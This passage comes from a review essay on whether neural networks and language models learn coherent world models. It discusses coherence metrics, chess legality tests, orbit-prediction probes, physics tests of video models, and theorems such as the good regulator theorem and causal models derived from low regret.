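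`energy = Σ(neighbouring words) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²`

A low value means the layout of the activations resembles the grid. The models then saw a few pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. On the 4×4 grid they succeeded only about 40 percent of the time, and they generally did worse on larger layouts. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75 percent right. So they could learn the rule, and their activations reflected the grid, but they often failed to apply the rule to that grid. Closed reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable. Outside researchers can test only those models' answers, not their activations.

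In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues got models to use the grid more by putting up to 32 worked examples before the problem. Each example had its own walk, rule and answer, with the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Accuracy improved across nine models from seven families. Yet probes could read the current grid about equally well with or without the examples. The examples changed where in the activations the grid was encoded, so a probe trained on prompts with examples couldn't read the grid correctly from prompts without them.

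To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers erased it from the activations and, for comparison, erased an equally large but unrelated part. Erasing the grid lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing the unrelated part did. This difference was greater when the prompt included worked examples, which suggests that the examples made the models rely more on the grid. Matsutani and colleagues describe the models' use of the grid as partial, and acknowledge that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words. Because the grids stay fixed, the results don't show whether worked examples would help a model keep track of a world that changes.

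Even so, the finding is a problem for reliability claims based on probes. The probes decoded the grid about as well when a model made little use of it as when it used it more, so no one could have predicted from the probe's score alone which prompt would get better answers.

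## Testing whether the encoded state is coherent

Researchers can test a network's outputs without probing its activations. The most obvious test is to count how many of its predicted moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that an almost perfect score on this test can be very weak evidence that the encoded state is coherent.

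The game is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a predictor encodes nothing about the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predictions are still valid in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the game is nearly over.

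The predictor lacks coherence, which means treating all histories that lead to the same state alike, and histories that lead to different states differently.

### From finite automata to two metrics

Vafa and colleagues describe the true world as a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of tokens, and a function that gives the next state for each state and token. It also specifies which states are acceptable, here all except a "reject" state. Every illegal move leads to the reject state, and no move leads out of it. In the Connect-4 game, a state is a list of seven column heights, the tokens are the numbers 1 to 7, and each legal move adds one to a column's height, so the histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same state.

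Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, any two different states in the smallest automaton for a given set of valid sequences have at least one continuation that is valid from one but not from the other. That continuation may be long. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold three. All seven columns are still open after the moves "1, 2" and after "1, 1", so no single move distinguishes the two states. But playing column 1 twice more is legal after "1, 2" and illegal after "1, 1". Vafa and colleagues give an example on a larger board where the shortest continuation that separates two positions has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

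To turn this into a test, take two states q₁ and q₂, and histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to them. Let L_W(q) be all the continuations that are valid from state q in the true world W, and L_m(s) all those the network m accepts after history s. The boundary B_W(q₁, q₂) contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but become invalid from q₂ at their very last token. B_m(s₁, s₂) is the same thing according to the network. The two scores are:

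`recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|`

`precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|`

The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences it produces that are real.

The distinction metrics are the average recall and precision over pairs of different states. The compression metric uses two histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so the network scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after each history and 0 otherwise. The Connect-4 predictor treats every history alike, so it has a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A network therefore has to do well on both compression and distinction.

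Networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so a tester has to choose the probability above which a token counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues chose 1 percent. Because they can't check every continuation, in the compression test they sample 30 from the network after one of the two histories and check whether it accepts them after the other. Thirty samples may miss a difference. The network can also fail because of a small difference, such as a token with a probability of 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after the other. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that such a threshold is ad hoc.

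### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to networks that give directions in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example is a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

They trained networks on three kinds of route between these points: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. On new pairs of start and destination from the same source, between 96 and 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time.

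| Training routes | Next turn valid | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the first two measures, all three networks appear to have learned the map (the scores of 1.00 for valid turns are rounded). But the networks trained on shortest paths usually treated two routes to the same place differently, and even the random-walk network did so for half of the states. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, the random-walk network had a perfect compression score, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

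They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its real place and uses real streets as long as a route is valid. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds the street that lets the route continue for longest. The map for the random-walk network contains streets that point the wrong way for their label and streets that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors can't be explained as random mistakes added to a correct map. However, the algorithm has to draw a single street map whether or not the network contains one, so the drawing shows that the routes are inconsistent but doesn't show what the network contains.

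The researchers then tested what happens when a driver has to leave the planned route. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random valid one. They made sure the destination could still be reached, and counted the routes that stayed valid to the end. Quanta Magazine describes the test slightly differently, as closing streets.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
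|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

At the 1 percent detour rate, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. The shortest-path examples average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes should have included a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have made most of those routes invalid.

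The random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states, but still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when, on average, half of the turns were detours. Its near-perfect distinction scores match this robustness much better. Three networks are too few to establish which metric predicts failures, but a poor compression score alone doesn't mean that a network will fail when something unexpected happens.

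### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found an even greater contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random legal games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the moves with other legal moves, the network trained on random games still played legally throughout 97 percent of its games, compared with 5 percent for the one trained on championship games.

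The random-game network's high scores don't show whether it uses a general rule or a collection of local heuristics. The tests compare only outputs, and the researchers sampled the positions from random games, so a large enough collection of heuristics could also pass.

For language models, the researchers used puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" each leave the same possibilities, with A in the middle and B and C at the ends. A model that understands this should judge the same further statements to be possible after either one. They checked this by giving the model a set of statements and asking whether a further one was possible.

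GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough statements to fix the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the highest compression score, 0.53. (The paper's text puts every model below 0.40, but its own table gives this higher figure.)

The scoring was strict. For each state, the researchers tried five further statements after both histories and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that judged 90 percent of statements correctly would pass for only about 37 percent of states. The results therefore show that these models' judgements were often inconsistent, but not that most of them were wrong. The models are also old, and there seem to be no published compression or distinction scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

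### What the training data cover

In both the taxi and Othello experiments, the networks trained on random sequences were the most coherent. This makes sense because shortest paths and expert games visit only a small part of the possible states and use only a few of the legal moves in each, so a network trained on them can't learn to tell an illegal move from a bad one. But the networks trained on random sequences also had far more data, which may explain part of the difference. The random-walk taxi network was trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path network, and there were far more random Othello games than championship games.

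In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans for a blocks world and a simple delivery problem. They trained three versions on the same number of plans. The first learned from optimal plans, the second from random walks, and the third from random walks that never returned to an earlier state. They then stopped at a random step of a plan, listed every possible action, and checked whether the model gave all the valid actions a higher probability than any invalid one.

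| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Valid actions all ranked first, blocks | Valid actions all ranked first, deliveries | Goal reached, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 99% | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 4% | 59% |

All three versions planned almost perfectly on problems like those in training, which had three to five blocks. But only the version trained on plain random walks usually gave valid actions higher probabilities than invalid ones. Probes could still separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in every version. So the activations of the version trained on optimal plans contained a distinction that its output probabilities did not reliably reflect.

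The model may still have learned the rules. Training on optimal plans rewards only the best action and pushes the probability of every alternative towards zero, whether or not it is legal, so the order of the alternatives means little. The probes also showed gaps in what the models had learned about the state. Even in models trained on random walks, the probes could not reliably read which block was on which, although they could read perfectly whether the robot's arm was empty.

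Emami and colleagues found that removing repeated states made the random walks explore more widely but more than halved the score for ranking valid actions. It also removed some legal actions from the training data, such as putting a block straight back where it came from. For this test, seeing all the legal actions in a state seems to matter more than seeing more states, which complicates the paper's conclusion that better coverage of the possible states helps a model recover the world's rules. But the model trained on the plain random walks never reached the goal in larger problems with 6 to 10 blocks, although more than half of its plans contained only valid actions.

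Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small networks on six sets of chess games, using four training methods. They call a network sound if the move to which it assigns the highest probability is legal after every possible legal history, so a single counterexample shows that a network is unsound. To find one, they had a program play White against the network and choose legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. Even the network trained in the usual way on ten million random games played an illegal move in 97 percent of its games against this program, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

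For comparison, they also had White play random legal moves. These are the results for the networks trained only to predict the next token:

| Training games | Games in which the network made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95% |
| 10 million random games | 67% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 82% |
| 8 million games with Stockfish as White | 15% |
| 16 million games between people online | 11% |

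Here the random games gave worse results, even when the two sets were the same size. One possible reason is that a network trained on good games checkmates a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. The test is also different. To be sound, a network only needs to reliably find one legal move, while the tests of Vafa and colleagues require it to identify the other legal moves too. Random data help more with identifying all the legal moves, but a large set of sensible games can be enough for finding one, at least against an opponent who isn't trying to make the network fail.

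Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their networks, the board state a probe could read did not causally affect the next move, whereas in Othello-GPT it did. This is another reason not to generalise from the Othello-GPT result.

The training objective may also be part of the problem. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that next-token training mainly brings the activations for two histories closer together when the histories have the same next token. It therefore does little for two routes that begin with different turns but soon meet. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead brings the activations for such routes closer, but can also strengthen links that don't exist. In a toy world with only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, a network trained to predict two steps ahead also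 strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduce such shortcuts by also training the network's predicted activations to match the ones it later reaches. They report that this makes the network more robust on the taxi data.

### Legal chess moves as a running test

The illegal chess moves that Marcus cites are easy to check for, and people have tested each new generation of models for them. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released, could beat him.

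In 2025, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a sequence of four moves led both versions of GPT-5 to play an illegal move. The same sequence had already led o3 and several other models to do so. Around the same time, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess* that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com. These reports are compatible because Acher picked his moves to force a mistake.

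Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how much the position matters. They used 500 well-known positions, 500 that arose after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. These are the shares of illegal moves for two models at their lowest reasoning settings:

| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random placement |
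|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5, also with minimal reasoning, made illegal moves in 33.8 percent of all positions. The rules are the same in every position, so a system that applied them shouldn't do so much worse in unfamiliar ones. The models failed to work out which moves were legal in a position they had just been given. They can't have lost track of the game, because the prompt described the whole board.

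Some of the difference has other causes. Pleiss and colleagues counted answers that weren't in proper chess notation as illegal. These made up 14.4 percent of Claude's answers and nearly half of those counted as illegal, though they found the same pattern across positions when they scored the moves in a second notation. Random placement can also leave the player to move in check, which rules out most moves.

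GPT-5 makes far fewer illegal moves when it reasons more. The researchers scored every illegal move as a loss of 1,000 points, and with moderate reasoning GPT-5 lost an average of 299 points per move in the positions with randomly placed pieces. At most 30 percent of its moves there can therefore have been illegal, compared with at least 70 percent with minimal reasoning. In the well-known positions, the same calculation gives at most 1.2 percent with moderate reasoning. By contrast, *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions* (2026) found no consistent gain in legal moves from prompts that made models such as GPT-4.1-mini write much longer explanations.

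The most recent figures for whole games are second-hand. They come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a chess benchmark. The chatbot Claude wrote the summary in July 2026, and a York University website published it. The benchmark's "coherence" score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move, and doesn't compare histories. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. If these figures are right, at least 91.5 percent of GPT-5.4's games contained no illegal move.

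The summary attributes the remaining failures to a missing model of the board. Its main evidence is that an unspecified version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time without help and 73 percent of the time when given a list of them. But with a list, the model doesn't need to apply the rules or track the pieces, and the summary acknowledges that the test can't separate these two effects. It is also hard to attribute the 27 percent of moves that still weren't legal to losing track of the board, since the model only had to copy a move from the list.

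Newer language models can get through a chess game legally and play reasonably well, so earlier claims that language models can't do these things are out of date. There is still good evidence that language models apply the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions, although the best of it comes from models with little or no reasoning. No one seems to have published comparable figures for the strongest models with plenty of time to reason.

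Counting illegal moves also can't show whether a model treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same state. This would be easy to test in chess. The openings "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and "1. Nf3 e5 2. e4" reach the same position, so a tester could ask the model for Black's legal replies after each and compare the lists. The test requires no access to the model's probabilities, and longer games with reordered moves would make it harder.

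## Whether networks learn the laws of a domain or a set of shortcuts

Tests of coherence examine the answers a network already gives. Another way to find out what it has learned is to teach it something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a follow-up to the taxi experiment. Its main example is from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law of gravity, which also answers questions the ellipses alone don't, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Newton's law, or only a good way to continue a curve.

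### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples always fits many patterns, so how a learner treats new cases depends on its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues measure this bias by retraining the network many times. (They call the method an "inductive bias probe", but it isn't a probe in the sense used so far, because it changes the network's parameters and doesn't read its activations.)

Their simplest example is a walk along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. They first train a network on lists of steps, each of which is "left", "right" or "stay". Then they:

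1. give each position a random label, 0 or 1;
2. fine-tune the network on 100 lists of steps, each labelled according to where it ends;
3. have the fine-tuned network label new lists;
4. go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The lists "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. A network that had learned the line should therefore give them the same label every time, whatever that label is. Two lists that end in different places should get the same label only by coincidence. This gives two scores:

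`respecting state = P(same label | same state)`

`distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)`

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For continuous quantities, such as positions in space, they compare the network's outputs with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that is given the true state.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

For the orbit experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so that a transformer with 109 million parameters could learn orbits the way a language model learns text. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

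The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning, it gave similar answers for orbits with very different states (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, including these two:

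`F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))`

`F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)`

In the first, the distance from the star makes no difference at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and this search could use sines, cosines and exponentials. A result like cos(cos(...)) therefore shows that the predictions don't follow a simple law, but not that the network computes cosines. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, since light and heavy planets follow the same orbit, but this seems unlikely to fully explain the poor results. The fine-tuning data included two known forces from every test system, which gives some information about the masses. The results were also poor for pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses.

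### Boards grouped by their legal moves

On the line of five positions, all of the transformer's top predictions were legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On Othello, 99.9 percent of its top predictions were legal, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. Different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow every step. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. Four other types of network showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

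This fits the training, which rewards a network only for predicting the next move. It's also compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that almost the entire board can be read from Othello-GPT's activations, because a network can use the board to predict moves and still rely on something coarser when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

However, the two scores do not capture everything a network has learned. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, at least as good as the trained one. Yet when the researchers taught both to judge which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores did better on such tasks, but they do not state whether the correlations they report are positive or negative. Correlations calculated from the paper's tables have the same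 sizes but are negative, meaning that better scores went with worse results across the ten trained and untrained networks. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences this result.

### Three weak assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to the bins. When training starts, bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 1, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours. The network that Vafa and colleagues had released learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover coordinates from the tokens' learned representations with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. The law of gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise coordinates.

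They studied the problem further with a point that swings back and forth along a line. The error of the learned map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

`1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15`

By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. At large scales extra data helped less and less, whereas cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal.

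The poor map may not be the whole explanation. The figure of 0.86 describes only the input layer, and the network's predictions were almost perfect, so later layers must have recovered the positions in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might encode the map in a way that a linear probe can't read.

The first change was to use coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby points similar from the start. But small errors then built up when the network predicted a long stretch of orbit one step at a time, until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew off into space. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best token-based network at every amount of data tested.

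Even then, the network mainly encoded the shape of the ellipse. The third change was to limit how much of the past it could use. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position x is approximately:

`x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²`

The first two terms continue the planet's latest movement in a straight line. The last term adds the acceleration a due to gravity, which depends on where the planet is now. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided the network works out the effect of gravity. Linear probes found a clear difference between networks with long and short histories:

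| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian one predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training a network to predict as well as possible doesn't necessarily make it learn the underlying law. The ellipse is still correct for a single planet, where Kepler's and Newton's laws predict the same path. Their predictions would differ if a second planet came close, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such a case and only speculate that a Newtonian network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

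Their setting was also easier than the original because it had one planet and a star whose pull was the same in every example, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. They read the force with linear probes, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would pass the original fine-tuning test.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to that test because fine-tuning can overwrite what a network has already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the network without changing it. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's answers correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network must have contributed to the first probe's accuracy.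 That probe's answers were still off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula recovered from them contained Newton's 1/r² plus a leftover term.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so fine-tuning did not reward preserving information that the network would need for other stars. The criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but according to Vafa and colleagues, the five strange formulas came from thousands of systems with different stars.

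Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks had learned to predict well, and a linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140 percent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced this error to 18 percent by training the network to estimate energy. A failed fine-tuning test is weak evidence that a network lacked the relevant information, but much better evidence of how well the network will perform when fine-tuned for a new task.

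### What this does to the argument about explicit models

Liu and colleagues' network learned Newtonian forces after they built in the assumptions that nearby places are similar, that small errors in the past shouldn't matter much, and that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next. More data alone had not produced this result, and they did not write Newton's law into the network. Such assumptions are a middle option between writing a model by hand and leaving everything to learning.

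Marcus can cite this result in his favor because two of the assumptions concern space and time, which he lists among the frameworks builders should supply. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton told researchers to leave out simple ideas about space, and one such idea helped a lot here. But Sutton's supporters can reply that the network is still an ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols or objects, and that the bins were a human design choice whose removal helped. The network with fewer restrictions on its history also made the best predictions.

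The result seems to support Marcus on the need for prior assumptions, but not on the need for explicit models. The Newtonian network is no easier to interpret than other networks, and the researchers could find the force in it only because they knew what to look for.

They also knew which assumptions to choose, because Newton's law implies that two past positions are enough. The same assumption would fail for a hospital patient whose condition today depends on a drug taken last week, because a network limited to the last two readings would miss the drug.

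### Physics tests of video models

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models can discover physical laws from video alone, using simple shapes that moved and collided. The models performed perfectly in familiar situations, and scaling up improved their handling of new combinations, but they failed outside the range of their training. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the most similar training example, matching by colour first, then size, then velocity, and finally shape. Such a model would tend to treat a red square more like a red ball than like a blue square.

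Newer tests use more realistic scenes. Physics-IQ shows a model three seconds of a real experiment, then compares the next five seconds the model generates with what actually happened. In *GEOPHYS* (2026), four video models scored between 34.0 and 38.6 out of 100 when software picked the most plausible of 16 attempts. One of them scored 18.8 without this selection. But the benchmark had problems, and *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revised 57.6 percent of its samples. Roughly a quarter of the pairs among six models then swapped places in the ranking.

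LeCun's JEPA design predicts abstract summaries instead of images, so researchers test it with a method from infant research. They show the network two almost identical videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as a solid object passing through an obstacle. The network passes if its prediction error, or "surprise", is higher for the impossible video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) reported that V-JEPA, the video version, can tell possible from impossible events in this way without further training.

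Later results are much weaker. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on 2,048 pairs of videos from another benchmark. The model picked the impossible video 50.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Further training on video raised this to 55.6 percent, and adding physical measurements raised it to 57.8 percent. In one scene from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball stayed hidden for almost 200 frames, and V-JEPA's measured surprise was no higher for the impossible outcome than for the possible one. Even a high score can mislead, because researchers usually average surprise over the whole video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that the average may reflect differences elsewhere in the scene, and instead measures surprise only where the violation is visible.

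A video can also look plausible but misrepresent the conditions it is supposed to show. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) reserves the word "simulator" for models whose multi-step predictions depend on the action taken and respect the laws of the domain. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested part of this definition by giving ten video models a starting image and a description that included gravity, friction and speed. The study measured the gravity in a generated video by replaying the scene in a physics simulator with different values and finding the one that best matched the objects' motion. In one model's video, the description specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², but the objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², stronger than Earth's.

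The models' typical gravity errors ranged from 73.5 to 140.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for correct videos measured the same way. Some of this error comes from videos in which nothing measurable happened, which the researchers counted as 100 percent wrong. But the gravity in the models' videos also hardly varied with the gravity in the descriptions, with rank correlations between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct videos.

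The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome, such as a fast-moving book that tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one that doesn't. When the descriptions could mention the expected outcome, the best model got both outcomes right in 42.1 percent of the pairs that the software could judge. Without such hints, no model exceeded 12 percent. This supports a worry in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text described it falling. The ten models don't include Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora, so the results may not apply to them.

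Li and colleagues reduced one model's errors by fine-tuning it on simulated videos with varied physical conditions. On types of interaction it hadn't seen in training, its gravity error fell from 140.3 percent to between 39.8 and 68.6 percent, and its speed error fell from 93.1 percent to between 13.0 and 16.4 percent. The tests included no new objects or ranges of values, and the model's outcomes didn't always improve when its measurements did.

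The two final versions also had a component that encodes the numbers in the description smoothly, so that similar values of gravity get similar codes. This resembles the first assumption of Liu and colleagues, applied to quantities instead of places. Errors on the unfamiliar interactions fell further after the researchers added this component and continued the training, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the additional training.

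## Theorems that derive a world model from competent behaviour

The experiments described so far looked for world models in particular networks. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any sufficiently competent system must have one, whatever its design. If they are right, we only need to ask how accurate a very capable system's world model is.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest such result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds with R to an event S in some system, which together produce an outcome Z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is higher the more unpredictable the outcome is:

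`H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)`

The best regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. Suppose a thermostat sets the heating according to the weather, but on mild days it sometimes chooses "high" and sometimes "low", which gives two different room temperatures. It isn't optimal, because it could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the same setting on mild days. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only if every response leads to the same outcome, and then the variation is unnecessary. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event, such as "high" for cold weather, "low" for mild and "off" for warm.

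Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model, but it is only a look-up table and can't be used to predict tomorrow's weather. It doesn't even have to distinguish between events. If a room with the heating off stays at the same temperature in all weather, a thermostat that always chooses "off" satisfies the theorem. So does one that keeps the room at a constant 5 degrees, because low entropy requires only a predictable outcome, which may be a bad one.

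*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby state some of the limits themselves, noting that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is more complicated than necessary, and that "model" has so many possible definitions that almost any claim like their title could be true under one of them.

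### Causal models from low regret

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something much closer to the slogan. Their agent makes a decision to maximise its utility, which is a numerical score. Its policy is its rule for choosing, and its regret is the utility it loses on average compared with the best policy:

`regret = E[utility of the best policy] − E[utility of the agent's policy]`

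"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" describes the world as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The paper proves that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every distribution shift in a large set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact when the regret is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

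The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella without looking at the sky or a barometer. Taking the umbrella scores +1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home scores 0. The agent should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50 percent.

We want to find the ordinary chance of rain, p, from the agent's decisions alone. We tell it that someone will force rain on a random fraction q of days, which makes the total chance of rain q + (1 − q)p. We then raise q from zero, and the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375. So:

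`0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.2`

Next we tell the agent that someone has also pushed the barometer's needle down. If it still switches at 0.375, its decisions imply that the needle has no effect on rain. If we instead tell the agent that someone has lowered the air pressure, and it switches at 0.167, the chance of rain at low pressure must be 40 percent. Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the whole graph and its probabilities, including those of variables the agent never observes.

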